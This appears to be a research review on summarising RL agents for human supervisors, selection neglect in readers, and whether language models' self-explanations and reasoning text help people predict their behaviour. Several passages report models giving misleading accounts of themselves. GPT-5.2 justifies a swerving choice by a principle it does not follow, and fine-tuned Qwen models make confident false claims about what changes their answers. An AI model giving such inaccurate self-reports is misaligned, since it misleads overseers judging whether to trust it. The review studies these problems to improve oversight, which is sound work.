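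A designer who has no action values can look at how random the agent's choices are, and treat a state as critical if the agent nearly always takes the same action there. This fails for agents that have a fixed choice in every state, as many do when trained only to maximise reward. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards random behaviour, so that the agent acts purposefully only where its choice matters. They still found action values more reliable, because an agent can exploit quirks of the simulator to look random.

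All these scores depend on what the agent has learned about the task. An agent that has not learned to stop at red lights might assign values of 10, 9, 9 and 9 at a junction where the true values are 10, 0, 0 and 0. This mistake would keep the junction out of the summary, even though it is the mistake the reader most needs to see. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents to reduce this problem.

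### Choosing between Pac-Man players

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through simulated games and keeps clips of the states that score highest for importance. Once the summary is full, a new clip replaces the lowest-scoring one only if its important state scores higher. In the experiments, HIGHLIGHTS ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each, including ten states after the important one so that viewers could see what happened next.

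The five clips can end up showing nearly the same thing. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps the one with the higher score. Suppose the summary has several clips of Pac-Man narrowly escaping ghosts, all scoring 9 or more, and one of him eating a power pellet, scoring 4. If another narrow escape scores 8, HIGHLIGHTS replaces the power pellet clip with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the most similar one already in the summary, rejects the new one and keeps the power pellet clip.

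Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents. The first had trained for 200 games and averaged 2,262 points, the second had trained for 400 games and averaged 2,732, and the third had trained for 2,000 games and averaged 3,826. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents each time they picked the better agent.

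In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing correctly were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. Clips from the start were especially misleading when people compared the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir think this was because the strongest agent took more risks early on. They note that participants often called its play risky.

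In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips in all three comparisons. In the hardest one, between the agents with 200 and 400 games of training, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.007). The two methods did not differ significantly in the other two comparisons.

The reasons participants gave help explain that result. The diverse summary of the weakest agent included a clip in which the ghosts caught it, and participants often mentioned this, with one writing that it "gets caught by the ghosts at least once". They were right about which agent was better, but a single capture is weak evidence of how often an agent is caught. If the algorithm had happened to pick a clip of the better agent being caught, the same reasoning would have led them to the wrong choice. Amir and Amir recommend telling readers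 how likely the agent is to encounter each state, so that they do not give particular events too much or too little weight.

People were not reliably more confident when they were more accurate. When people in the first experiment compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is enough because they do not know what it leaves out.

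Another weakness, identified in *I Don't Think So* (2021), is that two agents' summaries may look alike even when one agent is far better overall. Different agents are likely to treat the same states as important, such as reaching the goal or escaping danger, and they may also act alike in those states. The paper develops a method that summarises disagreements between two agents, as Amir and Amir had suggested for comparisons. Importance-based summaries remain in use, however. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers both HIGHLIGHTS and critical states, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study.

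### Wrong actions and missing states

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether critical states help people decide when to take control. Under the simple rule they proposed, supervisors leave the agent alone unless a situation seems critical. If it does, they trust the agent if the summary showed it handling a similar situation. Otherwise they take over, because the agent probably does not treat its choice as important.

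The researchers first used the game Pong to test how people respond to flaws in a summary. They split 72 participants into six groups of about 12. One group read only the agent's win rate. Each of the other five saw a set of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, two included states that were not critical, and one showed the agent taking a wrong action.

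The wrong action had by far the largest effect. Compared with people who saw the correct set, people who saw the wrong action trusted the agent less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control more often, even in a state where the choice mattered only a little (p < 0.01).

The missing state did not significantly lower any of the three ratings. In that state, the paddle had to move up immediately to reach the ball, so by the researchers' rule people should have taken over whenever it occurred. People who saw summaries with missing or unnecessary states tended to take control more often than those who saw the correct set, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. Someone who has seen the agent reach one difficult ball may assume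 it can reach others. With 12 people per condition, the study could also have missed a fairly large effect.

The main experiment used the two driving policies that crashed at similar rates even though the weaker one failed in simple traffic. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each policy, a one-minute recording of each policy, or each policy's behaviour in random states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations, seven of which were critical.

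People who had seen the critical states were more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not distinguish significantly between the two. The critical states contained real clues, since two of the worse policy's examples were not critical and its examples showed simpler situations on average, which suggested that it might not cope with harder ones.

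People who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy. That is helpful with the better policy, but the worse one failed in two of the seven critical test situations. A summary can therefore help people tell two agents apart and still lead them to trust the worse one too much.

The questionnaire results were less clear. People who saw the critical states tended to rate the better policy higher on every question, including trust, but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate analysis, participants agreed significantly more with the better policy's choice of critical states (p = 0.01). The behavioural result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of policies and a few traffic situations.

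The selection method also makes the rule for supervisors harder to apply. For each policy, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps, took the 10% with the highest scores, sorted those 1,000 states into ten groups and showed the top state from each. This left out 990 states that the policy also rated as critical. The researchers grouped states by the neural network's internal features, so a state that looks new to a person may be in the same group as one of the examples. Its absence from the summary does not show that the agent failed to recognise it.

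The 10% cut-off also produces 1,000 "critical" states for every policy, however many really matter. An example that seems unimportant could therefore mean that the policy misunderstands the task, or it could be there only to fill the quota. Huang and colleagues leave open what to do with a policy that performs well but has strange critical states, though they suspect it will fail in situations unlike those it trained on.

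### How selection distorts frequency

Suppose a tenth of an agent's states are critical, and it fails in 30% of those and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. A summary of ten critical states chosen at random would show about three failures, so a reader who took the examples as typical would think the agent fails about ten times as often as it does.

Ten states chosen at random from the agent's behaviour would show the correct failure rate on average, but about 74% of such summaries would contain no failures. With ten critical states, the chance of seeing no failures is only about 3%. Selecting critical states is therefore a good way to show readers how an agent fails, but it gives them a poor idea of how often it does.

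Readers cannot tell from the examples alone how large the distortion is. The agents in this table are invented, and "critical" means the agent itself rates the state as critical.

| Agent | Share of states that are critical | Failure rate in critical states | Failure rate elsewhere | Failures expected in ten critical examples | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 0% | 3 | 3% |
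| B | 1% | 30% | 0% | 3 | 0.3% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 10% | 3 | 12% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 3.3% | 0 | 3% |

Agents A, B and C would produce similar summaries, though C fails 40 times as often as B. Agent D looks perfect in its summary but fails as often as A. All its failures occur in states that it wrongly rates as unimportant, like the junction with the red light. The choice of examples can therefore make an agent look much worse or much better than it is, depending on whether it correctly identifies the states where its choices matter.

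### When a teacher chooses the examples

A reader can learn something from what is missing if they know why it is missing. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled this for examples chosen by a teacher. The teacher prefers examples $d$ that make the learner more likely to believe the true hypothesis $h$, and the learner takes this preference into account:

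$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h) .$$

The number $\alpha$ describes how strongly the teacher prefers helpful examples. At zero, the teacher chooses at random.

Suppose a car stops at red lights, and a reader thinks it equally likely that the car does or does not also stop for pedestrians. The summary contains only successes, and the only one in it is a stop at a red light. If the car does stop for pedestrians, a random selection would leave this out half the time. If it does not, there is nothing to show. The reader should therefore put the probability that the car does not stop for pedestrians at

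$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67 .$$

Suppose the reader thinks a teacher with $\alpha = 1$ chose the examples. If the car did stop for pedestrians, the reader would give the truth a probability of 0.33 after seeing only the red light, and 1 after seeing both examples. The teacher would therefore show only the red light with probability 0.33/(0.33 + 1), or 0.25. Replacing the last 0.5 in the denominator with 0.25 raises the reader's belief that the car does not stop for pedestrians to 0.80. Each time the teacher anticipates the reader's reasoning and the reader allows for that, the belief rises further, to 0.86, then 0.89, and eventually approaches 1. Two readers who see the same clip can therefore draw conclusions of very different strength if they disagree about who chose it.

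*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* reports three experiments with different types of concept, and the model fitted people's choices and inferences well in all of them. A study of children by Bonawitz and colleagues, described in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, is also consistent with the model. Children who watched a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy concentrated almost entirely on that function, although the toy had several. Children who saw no demonstration were more likely to explore and find the others. The first group may have reasoned that a teacher would have shown them any other functions, or the demonstration may just have drawn their attention to one part of the toy.

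Teaching does not always narrow exploration. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* cites earlier work in which teachers' open-ended questions conveyed useful knowledge without discouraging children from exploring. The wording of a demonstration can also affect how children imitate it. In an experiment described in *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, children copied unnecessary actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it".

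A reader who treats missing examples as evidence assumes that whoever chose the examples knows what the agent can do and wants to convey it. That assumption fails for an algorithm like HIGHLIGHTS, which may omit clips of pedestrians because the agent handles them badly, because the agent rates them as unimportant, or because five other clips scored higher. It can also fail for a company selling the agent, which may know what the agent can do but prefer not to show its failures.

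### When readers ignore what is missing

A sceptical reader should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose four companies have agents with success rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and each can publish its rate or say nothing. If buyers assume that a silent company's agent is average, at 75%, the two best companies will publish. Buyers will then assume 65% for the two still silent, so the company at 70% will publish too, and buyers can conclude that the last silent company has the worst agent.

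In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a game in which senders could share or withhold private information. Senders shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and they correctly anticipated how receivers would respond on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found a similar error when a computer chose what to show and participants knew its rule. They had to estimate the average of six numbers drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, and added others only if needed to reach three.

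In one round, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was (520 + 140)/6 = 110. Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would say 130. The mean answer was 119, compared with 110 in a control group that also saw a 70 in place of each hidden number.

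The middling average combines results from two common strategies. Some participants corrected fully for the hidden numbers, while others ignored them and averaged the numbers they could see. Of the participants who answered consistently across rounds, 87% used one of these two strategies. Six practice rounds with feedback did not reduce the error.

Most people who went wrong seem not to have thought about the hidden numbers. When Enke hid numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct, many people still ignored them, even though they knew the numbers in this task average 100. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the average error by around 40%, and the median error by more. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased the error, even when the hidden ones were no harder to work out. If this carries over to summaries of agents, a reader trying to follow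 several complicated clips will be less likely to wonder what was left out.

Selection also misleads people who learn from each other's results. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people could observe others' outcomes.

The experiments on teaching and on withheld information do not contradict each other, because they differ in who chooses what to show and why. People can draw strong conclusions from an omission when they think a helpful teacher made it. When a computer or a self-interested sender decides what to show, many people treat the cases they see as if nothing had been left out. The Pong result looks more like the second pattern, but it is weak evidence. Readers of agent summaries may not think about who chose the examples.

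### Looking for a pattern and missing the exceptions

Even when a summary includes an exception, readers may not adjust their expectations. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder's *The Hazards of Explanation* reports two experiments, one with artefacts and one in a social setting, in which people learned to sort items into categories. Explaining usually helps people learn because it leads them to look for broad patterns. But when the patterns had exceptions, people who tried to explain what they saw learned less well because they overgeneralised.

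In *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, the same researchers studied a task closer to reading a summary, in which people learned to predict and explain individuals' behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked whether explaining makes people look for regularities even when doing so is harmful.

Suppose a delivery robot stops for people in nine clips but fails to stop for someone crouching in a tenth. A viewer who just remembers the clips is more likely to worry that the robot won't stop for the next person who crouches than one who has to explain its behaviour, who may settle on "it stops for people" and dismiss the tenth clip as a glitch. When an agent usually works, its rare failures may be the most important thing to learn about it.

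These results are a reason to be cautious about asking people to explain an agent to help them understand it. A designer could also ask them which clips don't fit their explanation, or show an exception beside a similar case that the agent handled well. The experiments did not involve AI agents, so they did not test whether either step would help readers of agent summaries.

### Labelling a summary

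A reader can correct for selection only with information that the examples do not contain. Let $c$ be the share of states that are critical, $f_c$ the failure rate in those states and $f_o$ the failure rate in all others. The overall failure rate is

$$c\,f_c + (1-c)\,f_o .$$

The examples give a rough idea of $f_c$, as long as the designer chose them without regard to whether the agent succeeded. The reader needs a label to learn the rest. For agent A, the label could explain that the ten clips are a random selection from the 10% of states that rank as most critical under the agent's own values, that the agent failed in 30% of all such states during testing, and that it handled 100 randomly chosen other states without failing. The label should also mention that nobody tested the agent in rain or snow.

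From the label's selection rule, readers can see why a case might be missing, including that the agent may not have recognised it as critical. From the 10% share, they can work out that a 30% failure rate in critical states adds 3 percentage points to the overall rate. The designer should also report the measured 30%, because ten clips are a small sample. If the true rate is 30%, about 15% of such summaries would show at most one failure, and another 15% would show five or more.

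Testing the states that the clips leave out narrows the estimate of the overall failure rate. Without those tests, the rate could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. After 100 random checks of those states without a failure, their failure rate is probably below 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), so the overall rate is probably below about 6%. These figures don't cover rain or snow, so the label has to mention those conditions separately.

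*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) tested how much people benefit from knowing how the evidence they see was selected. Participants had to guess whether 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls in an urn were red. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, showed every red one and showed each blue one with a 10% probability. This resembles a summary that includes every failure but few successes. Even if only 10% of the balls in the urn are red, slightly more than half of those shown will be red on average.

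Each of three groups had 62 people. All three contents were equally likely, so people who corrected for the selection should have guessed 60% about a third of the time.

| What participants knew | How often they guessed that 60% of the balls were red |
|---|---|
| The exact selection rule | 31.3% |
| That some balls were not shown | 53.1% |
| Nothing about the selection | 56.6% |

Telling participants the exact rule largely removed the bias, but a general warning barely helped. All three groups became more confident over the ten rounds, and participants who did not know the rule were about as confident as those who did. A note that a summary contains "selected examples" may therefore do little to help readers.

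Enke's hint worked better than this warning, probably because his participants already knew the selection rule and needed only a reminder to use it. The two results suggest giving readers the exact rule and repeating it when they make a judgement, for example on the screen where they decide whether to deploy the agent.

Readers of agent summaries have a harder task than people guessing the contents of an urn, because they must also work out what the failures have in common. A direct test would show every group the same ten clips, give each group either no label, a general warning or the full label, and ask how often the agent fails. Another group could see the overall failure rate printed beside the clips, so that they wouldn't have to work it out and could study how the agent fails.

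## Predicting a language model from its own explanations

A language model can generate a reason for its answer, whereas readers shown selected examples of an agent's behaviour have to infer why it acted as it did. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well the stated reason lets someone predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question.

Researchers test a language model's explanation by checking whether people or other models who rely on it correctly predict the model's next answers. They use this measure because they usually don't know the true causes of the model's answer, so they can't compare the explanation with them.

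### How the test works

The full test has five steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it refuses a loan to someone who earns $28,000 and gives low income as the reason.
2. The researchers alter the question, perhaps by raising the income to $60,000 or removing the applicant's debts.
3. A predictor, who can be a person or another model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and predicts the new answer.
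4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
5. The model answers the altered question, and the researchers score both predictions against that answer.

The score depends on whether the reader predicts what the model does, even when the model is wrong. If the model refuses a millionaire, a reader who expected the refusal predicted correctly.

Comparing users' predictions with and without an explanation goes back to Hase and Bansal, who tested in 2020 which explanations help users predict a model's behaviour. Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to language models' own explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), but their predictors always saw the explanation.

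### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues describe a reader as someone who has seen a question, the model's answer and the explanation $e$, and has formed a mental model $h_e$ from them. For a new question $x'$, $h_e(x')$ is either the answer the reader expects or $\bot$, meaning that the reader cannot tell. A question is simulatable if the reader can infer an answer. Precision is the share of simulatable questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's real answer $M(x')$:

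$$\text{precision} = P\big(h_e(x') = M(x') \;\big|\; h_e(x') \neq \bot\big) .$$

Generality measures how varied the simulatable questions are. Researchers calculate it as one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions, so a hundred near-copies of one question have little generality.

An explanation can do well on generality and badly on precision, or the reverse. "I refuse anyone who earns less than $30,000" applies to many different applicants, but it is imprecise if the model often approves low earners who have a guarantor. "I refused because this applicant missed two payments in March and then changed jobs" may be perfectly precise, but it is little help in predicting the model's decisions about other applicants.

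Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, measured both quantities for longer outputs. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary, so they looked at its content. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event and any quotes, a reader can expect its summary of another article to include that article's key event and quotes. Annotators checked whether the new article contained each element and, if it contained them all, counted how many appeared in the model's summary.

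For news summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 when the model wrote the explanation first and 0.89 when it wrote the summary first. For medical suggestions, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. Generality was about 0.5 for news and between 0.20 and 0.26 for medicine. The gap in precision between news and medicine was similar in a larger automated test with three other models, where precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for news and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medicine.

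Medical advice can change with a single detail. Someone with chest pain during exercise might get advice to warm up properly. If they add that they have just started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may tell them to stop taking it, which its explanation of the earlier advice would not have led them to expect. Scoring was also harder in medicine, where GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of explanations into elements, compared with 96% for news. These errors probably do not account for the low precision, because precision rose to 1.00 when Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its earlier explanation to work from.

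One study doesn't establish its conclusion that explanations help users predict news summaries, because it had no condition without explanations and its annotators checked outputs instead of predicting them. Almost any news summary includes the key event, so a reader would expect it even without an explanation.

### Measuring the gain

Suppose a reader predicts a model's decisions on 100 altered loan applications. The reader gets 60 right without an explanation and 70 right with one. The explanation therefore raised accuracy by 10 percentage points out of a possible 40, or a quarter of the possible gain.

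Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this fraction Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with exp}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without exp}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without exp}}} .$$

The two accuracies are the shares of altered questions that predictors get right with and without the explanation, averaged over the original questions and over a group of predictors. An NSG of 1 means the explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means they do not help, and a negative value means they make predictions worse. In the example, the NSG is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.25.

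Dividing by the remaining errors allows a fairer comparison between easy and hard tasks, but it magnifies small changes when accuracy is already high. A rise from 96% to 97% also gives an NSG of 0.25, though only one more prediction in 100 is correct. NSG also measures only the net change in accuracy. The reader who went from 60 to 70 may have corrected ten mistakes, or corrected 18 and made eight new ones because the explanation was misleading.

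### Gains on ordinary decisions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models chose between two answers to questions about records from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would quit or whether a driverless car should swerve. For most datasets, each altered question used another real record that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoided impossible combinations such as medically inconsistent patients. Five language models, some of which were also among those tested, predicted the answers to 7,000 altered questions.

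Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. Predictors were right 64 to 75% of the time without explanations and 70 to 82% with them. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, with GPT-5.2 at 34.7%.

The gain varied widely between tasks, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from several smaller models made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30% for Gemma 3 12B. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

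Some errors are unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have had an NSG of 78%. Predictions made using the explanations reached 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Average NSG fell from 30–36% to 28–33%, depending on the model family. They treat the difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but most of the gain seems to come from having any competent account of why someone would give that answer.

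### No gain on unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for behaviour that is harder to explain. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model flag unexpected responses, then edit the prompts to find out what had caused those responses.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short function for producing random numbers. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

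Each investigation produced claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Predictors read the conversation and judged each claim, with or without the model's own explanation of its behaviour.

The explanations did not help predict the behaviour of either model tested, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-397B. This held for all five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

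The researchers then trained the two models on more than 20,000 explanations each, taken from the investigations. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate than with the conversation alone. The models claimed that specific edits would change their behaviour, and many of these claims were wrong. Strong predictors could already judge most edits correctly from the conversation, so believing a false claim was more likely to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

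Another test shows that an explanation can sound more candid without becoming more informative. Users described a quarrel, said who they thought was at fault and asked for the model's view. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned the user's opinion when explaining its answer. After training, it mentioned that opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer, and in 82% of cases where it had made little or no difference. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, mentioning the opinion in 61% of the first and 31% of the second.

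### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour explained | Two-way decisions about short records | Unexpected behaviour, mostly in real conversations |
| Altered cases | Similar records from the same dataset | Edits that an investigator thought might matter |
| Prediction | The model's new answer | Whether the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs |
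| Seen without the explanation | Original record, the model's decision and the new record | The whole conversation and the proposed edit |
| Strongest predictors | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Effect of untrained models' explanations | Gain for all 18 models on average | No gain for either model |

The choice of models cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because both included Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had an NSG of 29% in the first study and gave no gain in the second. Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering only in the first study, but the Gemma models' explanations also helped in that study, even though those models did not reason before answering.

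Stronger predictors do gain less from explanations. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of about 34%) and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2% (about 23%). But this does not explain the second study's result either, because the untrained models' explanations did not help even the weakest predictors in that study.

How much the predictor already knows probably matters more. Someone who has seen only the model's choice between two options knows little about how the model made it, so almost any account of the reasons will help. An explanation adds less for someone who has read a whole conversation, which already contains much of the same information.

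Karvonen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the results may differ because the tasks do. A model that judges whether a patient has heart disease probably relies on much the same symptoms as anyone else, and its explanation lists them. But a model that misreads a function because of its parameter names is unlikely to mention the names. If this is right, both results can be true, and self-explanations are least useful for the odd errors that a supervisor most needs to anticipate. Researchers could test this by varying only how surprising the behaviour is, while keeping the predictors and the baseline the same.

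### Why a model is a poor stand-in for a reader

Language models made all the predictions in these two studies, because studies with people are slow and expensive. Researchers often treat the results as evidence about people. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a model's prediction scores to approximate how useful explanations are to humans.

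A predictor may score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models of up to 15 billion parameters predict the output of text classifiers. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half the items, which means a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the category names scored over 70%, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations improved these scores little.

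In one task, the classifier sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method showed that words like "teeth" and "D.D.S." counted towards "dentist", while another showed that words like "Professor" and "Ph.D." counted against it. The predictor scored the same on average with both methods. A person who did not already know how such classifiers err might find one explanation far more helpful than the other.

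Scores can also be too high. To stop predictors from relying on what they already knew, researchers have replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues then tested an "explanation" that only revealed which category each label stood for. It beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that the form of an explanation greatly affects how much it helps a model predict answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Short justifications written after the answer raised the share of exact predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. Much of that benefit came from information about the passage, since reasoning written by one model also helped to predict the others. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite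 for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations were more useful than reasoning that was about five times as long. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a model's predictions match those of people, who must also be able to follow the explanation.

There is some evidence that models can replace people in the simpler task of checking whether a piece of information appears in a text. In the study of news summaries and medical suggestions, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. But predicting what a model will do also depends on the reader's assumptions about the model, and people may project their own judgement onto it.

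### People and models on the same test

Earlier in the year, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had both people and models predict a model's behaviour. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They explained their answers either by reasoning step by step or by justifying the answer afterwards. The researchers made seven sets of altered questions. Language models wrote three of the sets, and the other four used specific kinds of edit.

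Twenty-eight volunteers, all students, predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 questions. They made predictions first without the explanations and then with them.

| Alteration | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a condition | Asking whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher | 36% | 40% |
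| Replacing a term | Asking if a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% |
| Changing a quantity or degree | Asking if some birds fly instead of all birds | 82% | 84% |
| Adding facts | Asking if an animal is a good pet, given that it is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| New questions by language models (average of three sets) | | 53% | 53% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and Hong and Roth report no significance test, so the increase could be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from practice or from considering the questions a second time. Still, an explanation that raises readers' confidence far more than their accuracy is likely to worsen their calibration.

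Participants' comments suggest that people predicted well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the new question, and struggled when the question changed a condition the explanation did not cover. A persuasive detail led some to switch from a right prediction to a wrong one. One person read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and concluded that the model would judge police work to be dangerous.

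When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 made predictions for the same kinds of question, explanations appeared to help far more. On average, they raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. They also made both models less likely to predict that the new answer would be the same as the old one, particularly when the old one was wrong.

But the models could decline to predict, which counted as a mistake, while people always had to choose. For one set of altered questions, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 33% to 56%. It attempted 39% of the questions without an explanation and 66% with one, and about 84 to 85% of its attempts were right in both cases. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from answering more often. If it had flipped a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen by about 10 points instead of 23.

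The models were also poor at reproducing individual people's predictions. On the questions that people answered, the model's prediction matched the person's about 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

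## Reading reasoning text, action logs and work reports

A self-explanation is a model's account of why it gave an answer, while reasoning text, action logs and work reports look more like records of what happened. A reader has to decide whether to accept the result, and will probably also use the record to judge how far to trust the agent with the next job. Both judgements can be wrong if the record differs from what happened, or if the reader infers a connection that didn't exist.

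### Which sentence the model relied on

People tend to read reasoning text as an argument in which each step builds on earlier ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether the links that readers see are the ones the model uses. They counted each sentence as a step. To find out whether an earlier step influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier step, kept the rest of the text before the later one, and had the model write the later step again. In symbols, step $c$ influences step $t$ if

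$$f(T) \not\approx f(T \setminus c) .$$

$T$ is the question followed by all the steps before $t$, $T \setminus c$ is the same text without step $c$, and $f$ gives the model's next sentence. The sign between the two sides means the sentences differ in meaning. The model always chose its most likely next word, so random variation could not produce a difference. A second language model rated the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only clear cases (2 or less for a change, 8 or more for no change).

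The reasoning texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had correctly solved 15 school mathematics problems. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions about the texts. For each question, they saw the reasoning up to a target step and picked, from four earlier steps, the one whose deletion had changed the target step. As a hint, they also saw how the target step began after the deletion.

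Participants picked the right step 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same step, but that step was correct on only 10. Frequent AI users did no better than people who rarely used it, and participants already familiar with reasoning text scored 29%, against 30% for the rest. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

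The average combines participants' scores of 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Readers of Qwen3's text may have been drawn to steps that looked relevant but made no difference.

### Whether deletion is the right test

In one of the questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the earlier step "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that filler sentence, the model starts to plan what to work out first instead of stating the distance. Many readers would presumably choose another earlier step, which restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Deleting that step makes no difference, because the model can still find the distance in the problem itself.

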